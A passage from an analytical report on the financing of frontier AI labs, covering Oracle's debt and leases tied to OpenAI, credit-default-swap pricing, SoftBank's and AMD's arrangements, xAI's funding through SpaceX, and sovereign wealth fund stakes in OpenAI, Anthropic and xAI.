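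| Who | What they pay for | Where they get the money | What repays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan and other lenders | $9.6 billion of loans | depositors and investors | the buildings' owners |
| Crusoe and its partners | buildings and power, about $15 billion | the loans and their own equity | Oracle's rent over 15 years |
| Oracle | Nvidia chips, about $40 billion | bonds, shares and its software business | OpenAI's payments |
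| OpenAI | computing, as Oracle delivers it | shareholders and customers | customers |

The buildings and chips for 1.2 gigawatts together cost about $55 billion, none of which OpenAI has borrowed. That is $46 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $44 billion.

If OpenAI stopped paying, the lenders who financed the data center buildings would not lose money at first, because Oracle would still owe the rent. Oracle therefore protects these lenders much as Broadcom and Google protect those who lend for Anthropic's chips and data centers, except that Oracle owes every payment in its leases, while Broadcom capped its promise at $29 billion. Oracle would also still owe interest on the bonds it had sold to buy the chips.

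Those leases also last much longer than OpenAI's contract. In December 2025 Oracle disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers and mostly for 15 to 19 years. If OpenAI leaves after five years, Oracle must find other customers or pay rent on empty buildings for another decade or more. By contrast, Meta can leave Hyperion after four years if it compensates the lenders for a fall in value.

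In autumn 2025 JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged $38 billion of construction loans for two campuses in Texas and Wisconsin, which the developer Vantage is building for Oracle to lease. The loans last only about four years, with interest roughly 2.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate. Banks usually sell parts of such loans to other banks, insurers and funds. Once Oracle moves in, Vantage can replace the loans with longer-term debt, on terms that will depend on what lenders then think of Oracle.

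### S&P's downgrade

S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB− on 9 July 2026. One more step down would make Oracle's debt junk, and some institutions that are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt would have to sell it. Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the main American bond index (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). Its free cash flow in the year to May was minus $24 billion, and S&P estimated that the deficit could grow to $42 billion.

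S&P called OpenAI a key credit risk for Oracle. OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion that customers have contracted to pay Oracle, according to 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would be left with a lot of unused capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of their unused capacity for their own work and have more money in reserve, but S&P expected OpenAI's failure to hurt them badly too.

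Kevin Koharki, who teaches accounting at Purdue University, thinks S&P was too generous to Oracle. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026), he notes that S&P had to raise its forecast of Oracle's 2027 capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion and expects the company's free cash flow to be negative through 2027. S&P said Oracle's finances were not currently investment-grade, but it kept the rating because it expects Oracle to collect cash in the third, fourth and fifth years of its contracts.

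Koharki also objects that S&P forecasts a 412% rise in Oracle's debt from 2022 to 2028 but only a 271% rise in its interest costs, which would require much lower interest rates. This objection is less conclusive, because a company that borrows heavily late in a year pays only part of a year's interest on the new debt. More seriously, S&P's case depends on the later years of contracts with a customer that is losing $13.5 billion a quarter.

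Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote in July that a downgrade of Oracle to junk was not imminent and that the company could sell shares to protect its rating, according to 财联社. Selling shares has since become much more expensive. Oracle's share price fell more than 9% on 4 December, to below $100, and has halved this year, as 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026) reports.

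### What it costs to insure Oracle's debt

Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. On 4 December the premium for five years of protection on Oracle reached a record 384.87 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At that rate, a lender would pay about $385,000 a year to insure $10 million of Oracle's debt. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* summarizes the Reuters report that gave the 384.87 figure. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026) gives the same number from the data firm Markit.

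The premium s implies a chance of default over T years of roughly

chance of default ≈ 1 − e^(−s × T / (1 − R))

where R is the share of their money that lenders expect to recover. With the conventional 40% recovery, 384.87 basis points implies a 27% chance of default within five years. Investors probably think the real chance is lower, because sellers of insurance also want a reward for taking the risk. Banks that have lent to Oracle's landlords may also buy this insurance as a hedge, which pushes up its price.

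The premium was 198 basis points on 17 July, a week after the downgrade, and almost the same on 27 March, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. It has nearly doubled since July, but only 21 of the 187 added points came on 4 December, the day after the Journal reported OpenAI's missed target. Earlier doubts about OpenAI probably account for some of the rest, as do Oracle's own spending and the general fall in AI shares.

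Oracle's bonds due in 2031 now yield 8.47%, almost the same as the 8.5% lenders accepted on the unguaranteed junior notes for Anthropic's chips. An investment-grade company with decades of profits therefore has to offer about as much as a special purpose vehicle whose junior lenders depend entirely on Anthropic's rent and the value of the used chips. The comparison is rough, because interest rates in general may have moved since June.

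The price of the data center loans is harder to see because banks trade them privately. The broker TD Cowen wrote in January 2026 that several American banks had pulled back from lending for Oracle's sites, and that the premium on such loans had roughly doubled since September. Oracle's bonds have weakened considerably since then. Oracle's payments are supposed to repay its landlords' loans as well as its own bonds, so a bank has little reason to lend to a new Oracle landlord at a rate much below the bonds' yield, unless the building would attract another tenant.

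### SoftBank borrows against its shares

SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI in April, according to Capital Brief's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors*. It has borrowed heavily to pay for the stake. In March it arranged a one-year bridge loan of $40 billion, $10 billion more than it promised OpenAI in the same funding round. A bridge loan is meant to provide cash until the borrower sells assets or finds longer-term debt.

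SoftBank also sought a $10 billion loan secured by its OpenAI shares. If a borrower fails to repay such a loan, the lenders take the shares and sell them. They normally lend only part of the shares' value and demand more security if the price falls. Lenders can check the price of listed shares every day and sell them within weeks, but OpenAI's shares have no market price. 董 reports that SoftBank had to reduce the loan to $6 billion because the lenders had so much trouble valuing the shares.

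At the March valuation, an 11% stake was worth about $94 billion, so $6 billion was just over 6% of that. SoftBank may have pledged only some of its shares. If it pledged them all, the lenders gave OpenAI's valuation very little weight. The delay to OpenAI's listing prolongs the lenders' problem.

This borrowing makes SoftBank a less dependable backer. If OpenAI's value falls, SoftBank's lenders become more cautious just when OpenAI is likely to ask SoftBank for money. SoftBank's shares fell about 10% after the April report about OpenAI and dropped sharply again on 4 December. SoftBank has other assets, including most of the chip designer Arm, but investors value Arm partly for its role in AI, and Arm's shares fell more than 6% that April day. Alphabet and Meta, by contrast, have income that doesn't depend on their labs.

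### Nvidia's investment and AMD's warrants

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. That is $10 billion per gigawatt, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of what the hardware costs. The companies never signed a binding contract on those terms. Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in the March round, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that the full $100 billion was unlikely.

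The chip maker AMD pays OpenAI in its own shares. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD chips, and in return AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in portions as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last portion requires a share price of $600, about three times what it was on the day of the announcement. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt, roughly half the cost of a gigawatt's hardware.

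The warrants work like a discount that OpenAI receives after it buys. OpenAI or a supplier must first finance the chips, and OpenAI must then sell the shares or borrow against them to get cash. The warrants' value also depends on how investors feel about OpenAI. AMD's shares fell 3.4% the day after the Journal's April report. If OpenAI's sales were weak enough to put its funding in doubt, AMD's share price would probably miss the higher targets, and OpenAI would lose much of the discount.

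### From doubts about OpenAI to fewer data centers

Investors once bought a company's shares on news of a deal with OpenAI. By December 2025 the connection had become a burden for OpenAI's partners, as Vlastelica described in *OpenAI goes from stock market savior to burden as AI risks mount* (2025). Higher share prices and cheap debt had helped partners build for OpenAI, and building becomes harder when share prices fall and debt gets more expensive.

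A gigawatt of data center capacity might need $30 billion of chips, which Oracle finances over five years, and $14 billion of buildings, which a landlord finances over 15. If both borrow at 5.5% and repay in equal yearly installments, their payments total $8.4 billion a year. At 8.5%, the total is $9.3 billion, about 10% more. Oracle's contract with OpenAI covers about 4.5 gigawatts and brings in an average of about $13 billion a year for each. Oracle could absorb the extra interest on a contract it has already signed and charge more for the next one.

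A limit on how much Oracle can borrow would matter more. S&P has said that Oracle's rating could come under pressure if its debt rises relative to earnings, or if free cash flow is still negative in 2028. Another large data center would worsen both measures for years before it earned anything. Banks also limit how much they lend against any one company's commitments, so if Oracle is the tenant, a loan to a new landlord counts toward the same limit as loans to its existing landlords.

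Several projects have already run into such limits. TD Cowen wrote in January that Oracle had failed to secure some leases because the developers could not find financing. In December 2025 Blue Owl declined to fund a one-gigawatt site in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI, although Oracle said the developer had chosen a different partner and work was on schedule. The following March, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a planned expansion at Abilene after long talks about financing. OpenAI's needs had also changed during the talks, so financing was only part of the reason.

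OpenAI can turn to other suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft have large contracts with OpenAI and borrow on much better terms than Oracle does, and the Emirati investors may provide capacity in the Gulf. But both cloud companies have other customers for their chips, including Anthropic. Oracle was valuable to OpenAI because it would borrow for a single customer on a scale that stronger companies had declined.

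### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI told the Journal that it had over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, and that it considers this enough to plan for the long term. If all of that is cash, and the company spends it about as fast as it runs up operating losses, the money would last about two years and five months, until early 2029. But the figure could include assets that OpenAI can't readily spend. The autumn round adds $11 billion, which would cover less than three months of losses at the current rate.

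OpenAI's business is also very large, and enterprise sales, its strongest part, are still growing. They more than doubled in the year to September and now provide most of its revenue. Businesses tend to spend more per user than consumers do, although they too spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments are about the same size relative to their sales. The Information reported in July that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments, equal to about 13 years of revenue at $50 billion a year. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments also equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Investors treat the two companies differently because Anthropic's sales grew 47% in a single quarter and nearly covered its costs.

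The $665 billion total may also overstate what OpenAI would have to pay in bad times. Its announced contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon alone add up to $688 billion, so the total must leave out some spending, perhaps because OpenAI has already used some of the capacity or can cancel part of it. OpenAI has adjusted its plans before. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. Three months later the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030, though only part of the difference is a reduction because the two figures cover different periods. Microsoft and OpenAI also changed their agreement three times between January 2025 and April 2026.

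Suppliers have good reasons to be flexible. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank all own stakes that would lose most of their value if OpenAI failed, and the first three would also lose a major customer. They might accept later payments or invest more to avoid those losses. Broadcom has already agreed to let Anthropic pay some of its rent with notes, and a similar arrangement could keep OpenAI running through a year or two of slow growth.

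Oracle would find it much harder to wait for payment. It owes rent and interest whether or not OpenAI pays on time, and S&P already expects its cash deficit to reach as much as $42 billion. If OpenAI deferred a quarter of an average year's payments, that would add $15 billion to the deficit. Microsoft and Amazon could afford to give OpenAI more time, but they stand to receive less of its future spending than Oracle does.

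## xAI: a frontier lab financed by its founder's companies

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and raised money for it from outside investors and from three companies he already ran: the social network X, the carmaker Tesla, and the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public four months later, so stock market investors now share the cost of a lab that Musk still controls.

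### Who paid at each step

xAI sold about $40 billion of shares in under three years, according to the prices and share counts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). X, SpaceX and Tesla bought about $4.3 billion of them. Musk may also have bought some personally, but most of the money came from outside investors, including Gulf state funds.

| Date | Step | Amount | Who took the risk |
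|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Shares at $1.00 | $1.0 billion | early investors, and X with $250 million |
| 2024 | Shares at $11.97 and $21.65 | $13.0 billion | outside investors |
| March 2025 | Merger with X | about $12.5 billion of X's debt | xAI's shareholders |
| June 2025 | Loans and notes | $5.0 billion | lenders |
| 2025 | Shares at $36.56 | $6.4 billion | outside investors, and SpaceX with $2.0 billion |
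| From late 2025 | Chip leases | $20.2 billion of rent | the chips' owners and their lenders |
| January 2026 | Shares at $75.46 | $20 billion | outside investors, and Tesla with $2.0 billion |
| February 2026 | Purchase by SpaceX | $250 billion of SpaceX shares | SpaceX's shareholders |
| June 2026 | SpaceX's listing | $75 billion | the public |

The two mergers moved risk between groups of shareholders. Musk had bought Twitter, now X, in 2022, partly with borrowed money. When he merged X with xAI, he valued the lab at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. xAI's investors now also owned a social network with a loan that cost more than 12% a year, and X's shareholders got a stake in a much faster-growing company.

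SpaceX then bought xAI with its own shares, valuing each xAI share at $75.46, the same price as in the January round. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion, so a shareholder who had owned 10% of SpaceX owned 8% afterwards. In exchange, that shareholder got part of a business that had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. At SpaceX's listing price of $135, investors from the January round held SpaceX stock worth about $97 for each xAI share they had bought at $75.46.

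### Chips leased from a director's firm

xAI also obtained chips through a special purpose vehicle. Affiliates of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners own the chips, and xAI rents them under three leases with total payments of $20.2 billion. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported a plan for the vehicle to borrow about $12.5 billion against the chips and raise the rest from shareholders. If xAI stopped paying, those investors would have to recover their money by leasing or selling used chips.

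SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees all three leases. The filing doesn't make clear which company signed, and a guarantee from SpaceX itself would be worth much more than one from xAI. Some of this debt is on SpaceX's books, unlike Meta's Hyperion financing. In November 2025 an xAI subsidiary sold equipment and leased it back on terms that accountants treat as a loan, so SpaceX records about $4.5 billion of debt for the deal.

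Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, so a SpaceX director profits from rent that SpaceX pays. Bloomberg's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) describes him as a longtime Musk ally who has backed SpaceX for more than a decade and controls about 4% of it. Valor may therefore agree to a deal that a lender without those ties would refuse.

### What SpaceX's credit was worth

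The purchase gave xAI a stronger borrower behind its debts, and the lab's borrowing costs before and after show how much that was worth.

| Date | Borrowing | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Equipment leases, probably xAI's | 22.6% |
| June 2025 | xAI's five-year notes | 12.5% |
| June 2025 | xAI's floating-rate loan | benchmark plus 7.25 points |
| March 2026 | SpaceX's bridge loan | benchmark plus 0.75 to 1.75 points |
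| June 2026 | SpaceX's bonds, costliest portion | 6.65% |
| October 2026 | SpaceX's private credit, costliest portion | up to 8.75% |

SpaceX borrowed $20 billion in March 2026 and used most of it to repay the older debts of xAI and X. The new loan's margin over the benchmark rate was at least 5.5 percentage points lower than the margin on xAI's floating-rate loan. That saves about $275 million a year on the $5 billion that xAI had borrowed in its own name. The margin is lower partly because the new loan lasts only 18 months unless SpaceX extends it. The old contracts also included early repayment charges, which would total about $670 million if the lenders collected them in full.

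The lenders were relying on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, and the loan agreement forbids SpaceX from selling it. Buying xAI had already put SpaceX in technical default on its own credit line, because xAI's debts raised the amount owed by SpaceX's subsidiaries above the limit in that line's terms. SpaceX had borrowed nothing on the line, and the banks waived the default a month later.

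The amount SpaceX could raise mattered more than the lower rate. xAI had borrowed $5 billion at about 12%. Within nine months of the merger, SpaceX had arranged $85 billion of debt, $20 billion of it due to be repaid from later fundraising, and had sold $75 billion of shares. The listing valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026), so SpaceX gave up about 4% of the company. Per dollar raised, that is slightly less than Anthropic gave up in November, although Anthropic had the better model and far more AI revenue. But SpaceX's investors were also paying for rockets and Starlink, and there is no way to tell what they would have paid for the lab alone.

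### Spending, losses and debt

SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $463 million in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025 (24/7 Wall St., *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next*, 2026). The company spent $15.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Starlink's profits can't pay for this spending. In 2025 the business that includes Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, less than the AI business lost. SpaceX as a whole, including xAI and X, generated $6.8 billion of cash from operations that year, a third of its capital spending. Starlink has helped xAI mainly by making investors willing to lend to SpaceX and buy its shares.

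*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI revenue, which includes X and rented computing, rose from $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.6 billion in the third. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.8 billion in the third quarter. Starlink earned $2.4 billion of that, so the AI and rocket businesses together made about $0.4 billion. In the first quarter, the AI business had an operating loss of $2.5 billion.

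Capital spending for the whole company, however, reached $19.6 billion. Analysts cited by Gerut expect it to rise from about $70 billion this year to $197 billion in 2028, and SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

SpaceX has $93.5 billion in cash, according to Scott (2026) in *Credit Markets Brand Oracle (NYSE*. It used up $16 billion in the second quarter, according to Peers in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*. At that rate the cash would last about a year and a half, and the $40 billion of private credit that SpaceX arranged in October would add seven or eight months.

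Even so, lenders have become more cautious. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in June, and by August every portion was trading below its face value, according to the investor Tunguz. The bonds due in 2056 had lost about a tenth of their value. The October loans were even more expensive. *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported an expected rate of about 7.75% on the part secured by chips. *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that SpaceX will pay up to 8.75% on the most expensive part, about two percentage points more than on the most expensive June bonds. Two extra points on the whole $40 billion would cost $800 million a year, less than SpaceX spent on AI equipment in an average week of the second quarter.

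Insuring SpaceX's debt for five years cost 2.96% a year on 25 November, a record, compared with 3.77% for Oracle. That premium implies a 22% chance of default within five years, using the same conversion as for Oracle. Scott cites the International Financing Review's judgement that this is a junk-level price, although SpaceX's official ratings are investment-grade. The price seems high for a company that last reported more cash than total liabilities, so buyers of the insurance are probably worried about SpaceX's future borrowing.

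### What Musk's control makes possible

SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk owns nearly all of them. DW estimates that he owned about 42% of the company before the listing. He now has about 82% of the votes, and only Class B holders can remove him as chairman or chief executive.

Musk's control of his companies lets him act very quickly. xAI built the first part of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days. It completed its $20 billion round in January 2026, and SpaceX bought the lab in February, refinanced its debt in March and went public in June. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in the merger, while an independent lab would have needed the consent of investors with competing interests.

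Musk's control also protects the lab from the funding failure that Bolton and Scharfstein describe. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's shares had fallen about 50% from their June peak by early August, partly because of its spending. Second-quarter spending was well above analysts' forecasts, yet SpaceX spent even more in the third quarter. Shareholders could sell their shares but couldn't make Musk stop spending. As at Meta, lenders and buyers of new shares can limit the spending by refusing to provide more money.

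### What it costs other shareholders

Other shareholders have little protection if Musk favours one of his companies over another. SpaceX's charter allows him to own businesses that compete with it and to take opportunities elsewhere. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf only if they hold, alone or together, at least 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Of the directors and executives whose holdings the filing lists, only Musk and Gracias own that much.

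Tesla's shareholders are also exposed to xAI. Besides investing $2 billion in xAI, Tesla sold it $506 million of goods and services in 2025, when Musk owned only about 20% of Tesla. The investment had gained 28% by the time SpaceX listed, so it has not obviously hurt Tesla's shareholders. But Musk had a much larger interest in xAI's survival than Tesla's other owners did.

The lab also depends on one person's attention. Musk runs several companies, and SpaceX carries no insurance against losing him. He has withdrawn support from an AI lab before. He was one of OpenAI's first donors, but he left its board in 2018 after a dispute over control and later stopped giving. OpenAI turned to Microsoft in 2019. Musk would find it harder to abandon xAI now that it is part of SpaceX, where most of his wealth lies, but he could still decide to spend the money on rockets. SpaceX says in its prospectus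 that it may move capital from data centers to other businesses if its needs change.

Despite xAI's funding, many of Musk's co-founders left after the merger. The shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to regulators that SpaceX's prospectus didn't mention the departures, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

### Renting Colossus to a competitor

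In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent part of its computing capacity to Anthropic. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). The capacity is spread across Colossus and its newer neighbour, Colossus II. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

SpaceX would receive nearly $45 billion over the full term, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, or about 5% of Anthropic's total commitments. But Anthropic is only ever bound to pay for the next 90 days, or about $3.75 billion, so SpaceX can't borrow against the contract as easily as TeraWulf borrowed against its ten-year lease. In return, SpaceX can take the chips back within three months if it needs them.

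Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* puts the capacity at about 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips. If the contract covered only that capacity, Anthropic would be paying about $50 billion a year per gigawatt, nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate of what a large cloud company's own capacity costs. Either the contract includes much more of Colossus II, or Anthropic is paying a great deal for chips that were available immediately.

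Cory Johnson, a market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, thinks SpaceX has computing capacity to rent out because its own model, Grok, has not impressed customers. He welcomes the short-term revenue but considers renting a worse long-term business, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). The economics support his explanation. Anthropic earned about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, so it could pay SpaceX's price and still earn more than it spent. If Grok could earn as much from the same chips, SpaceX would have good reason to keep them.

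Still, SpaceX appears to be trying to stay at the frontier. It told investors in May that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, and it spent more on AI equipment in the three months to June than in all of 2025. At that pace, the $15 billion a year Anthropic pays in rent would cover a little under a quarter of SpaceX's AI capital spending. Investors still have to supply most of the money.

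It is less clear whether SpaceX's spending is producing a leading model. Tunguz reported in August that Grok 4.5 ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, within six points of the leader. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released new models since then. Grok 4 ranked first on the same index when xAI released it in July 2025, but the lab has lost that position despite spending much more since.

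SpaceX might eventually find renting more attractive than competing. At its full monthly rate, Anthropic's contract would account for half of SpaceX's third-quarter AI revenue. Ending the contract would free computing capacity for Grok, but SpaceX would lose that income and strengthen the case of shareholders who doubt its spending. Keeping it helps a stronger competitor serve more customers. Amazon and Microsoft accept a similar trade-off, but they own shares in Anthropic and gain when it succeeds, while SpaceX gets only rent.

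### Other founders with money

Few founders could copy this arrangement. Jeff Bezos is backing Project Prometheus, which is developing AI for engineering and manufacturing and had raised $6.2 billion by November 2025, partly from him. That was far more than most new labs receive, but it would pay for only about a sixth of a one-gigawatt data center at Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. Bezos could sell Amazon shares worth many times the $6.2 billion. But he does not control Amazon's votes as Musk controls SpaceX's, so he could not decide alone to have Amazon buy the company and cover its expenses.

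By April 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion for Safe Superintelligence on his reputation alone, without releasing a product. The Chinese lab DeepSeek started with money from its founder's hedge fund. Musk had both a reputation and a company with a large, profitable business, but xAI still needed tens of billions of dollars from outsiders before SpaceX bought it.

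## Sovereign wealth funds as backers of frontier labs

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. Since 2024, funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Singapore have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. They usually invested alongside private investors and supplied a small part of each round. Their money mattered more to xAI in January 2026, and probably to OpenAI that autumn, when investors from the United Arab Emirates offered billions while others pulled back.

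### Who holds stakes

The most active buyer is MGX, which Abu Dhabi created in 2024 with the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Singapore's GIC and Temasek are older funds that invest in many industries. Saudi Arabia buys AI stakes through Humain, a data center and AI company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund (PIF). The table lists completed purchases.

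| Fund | Developer | Date | What the fund joined | Its own amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion round | not published |
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2025 | $6.6 billion sale of employees' shares | not published |
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion round | not published |
| MGX | xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion round | not published |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion round | reportedly hundreds of millions |
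| MGX | Anthropic | May and November 2026 | $65 billion round, then the listing | not published |
| QIA | xAI | December 2024 | $6 billion round | not published |
| QIA | Anthropic | September 2025 and May 2026 | $13 billion and $65 billion rounds | not published |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024 | $6 billion round | not published |
| Humain | xAI | early 2026 | $20 billion round | $3 billion |
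| GIC | Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion round, as joint leader | not published |
| Temasek | Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion round | not published |

Fortune (2026) lists the Gulf investors in xAI, and Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) describes MGX's part in the 2026 rounds. The table is incomplete. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) calls the March purchase MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, which would make six purchases in all.

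MGX's stake in Anthropic is the easiest to estimate. An MGX spokesperson put its paper gain at about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The gain alone equals 1.1% of that value. Including what MGX paid, the stake is probably between 1% and 2%, compared with 14.7% for Amazon.

Some of the largest reported sums were only intentions. In January 2026 Sam Altman visited Abu Dhabi's state funds to seek money for a round of at least $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). When the round closed in March, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had promised most of the money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that MGX was one of eight named investors in a portion of about $10 billion.

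The autumn talks involved more money. 金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资 多家基金或组建财团注资最高100亿美元* (2026) reported in October that a group of UAE funds might invest as much as $10 billion in OpenAI. 董 later described the group's commitment only as billions of dollars. The people who disclosed OpenAI's first payment from the round didn't name the investors, as Deutscher notes, so the UAE's part of it is unconfirmed.

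### Why a state might accept a lower return

A private venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years. A state saving oil revenue for later generations can wait longer and may accept a lower yearly return, which could let it pay much more for the same stake. If a stake will be worth $100 billion in ten years, an investor who requires 15% a year can pay $24.7 billion for it today, while one who requires 10% can pay $38.6 billion, or 56% more.

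Unlike a pension fund, Gulf governments also want their investments to help build an AI industry at home. Humain aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034, which would make Saudi Arabia the third-largest provider after the United States and China, according to Fortune (2025). Abu Dhabi wants to become a global center for AI, and Wamda (2025) describes MGX's stake in OpenAI as part of that plan. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi have land and cheap energy, but they need American chips and customers. An American lab that agrees to be a data center's tenant provides a customer and makes Washington more likely to approve the chips.

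The argument about patience applies less to MGX than to the other funds. In June 2026 MGX closed a $49 billion fund, $4 billion above its target, and much of the money came from outside investors. 卜 reports in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* that they include foreign pension funds and other large institutions, and that Abu Dhabi had never raised outside money on this scale. Those investors want a market return and will want their money back. QIA and GIC invest for their own governments and can wait longer for returns.

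### What the funds actually paid

The published terms offer little evidence that sovereign wealth funds give labs cheaper capital. Inc. Arabia reports that MGX bought shares alongside Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer and T. Rowe Price when OpenAI's employees sold stock in October 2025, at a company valuation of $500 billion. GIC and Coatue, an American investment firm, jointly led Anthropic's February 2026 round, in which all investors bought at a valuation of $380 billion. The state funds may have been willing to pay more than the other investors, but they had no reason to offer more than the going price. The funds therefore kept the benefit of their patience, and the labs' existing owners gave up as much of the company as they would have to any other investor.

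OpenAI's autumn round was a better test, because private investors were reluctant and a patient investor could have made a visible difference. Rounds normally have a lead investor who proposes terms and negotiates the valuation, but OpenAI had none and offered everyone a fixed price of $1.4 trillion, according to 金融界. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that by late October the UAE investors and Coatue were leading the round at $1.25 trillion. The Emirati funds may have been willing to accept lower returns than private investors, but they did not show it by paying the higher price.

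MGX also talks like an ordinary investor. Its spokesperson said that buying Anthropic shares over several rounds had kept the average entry valuation attractive. It owns stakes in all three rival labs, which fits better with wanting to profit from AI in general than with wanting a particular lab to win.

A state could instead subsidize a lab by charging it low rent on a data center. Those contracts are mostly secret, and they involve more money than the share purchases.

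### Humain's deal with xAI

In November 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI would develop a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia with Humain, using Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Humain then invested $3 billion in xAI's $20 billion round. In a statement published by Zawya, Humain said the investment built on the data center partnership.

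xAI received the $3 billion in cash, 15% of the round, and the prospect of a large amount of computing. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the data center would cost about $19 billion, more than six times Humain's investment. The companies have not published how they would divide that cost. If Humain paid all of it and rented the capacity to xAI, the rent could carry a real subsidy. Recovering $19 billion over five years takes $4.82 billion a year at 8.5% interest but $4.39 billion at 5%. The difference, $430 million a year, would add up to $2.2 billion over five years, not far short of the original share purchase.

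Humain received shares in xAI that became SpaceX stock when SpaceX bought the lab. They were worth about $3.9 billion at SpaceX's listing price. Humain also gained a well-known tenant, and xAI agreed to offer its Grok models across Saudi Arabia.

The money could be invested immediately, but exporting advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia requires an American licence. On the day of Musk's announcement, the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and the UAE's G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions are mainly meant to keep China from getting the chips or access to them. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs roughly 2 to 2.5 kilowatts, so 35,000 would use at most about 90 megawatts. More than four fifths of the planned data center therefore depended on later approvals. Humain had also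 announced a plan with Nvidia and Amazon for 150,000 chips in Riyadh, so the xAI project might not get all the chips Humain was allowed to buy.

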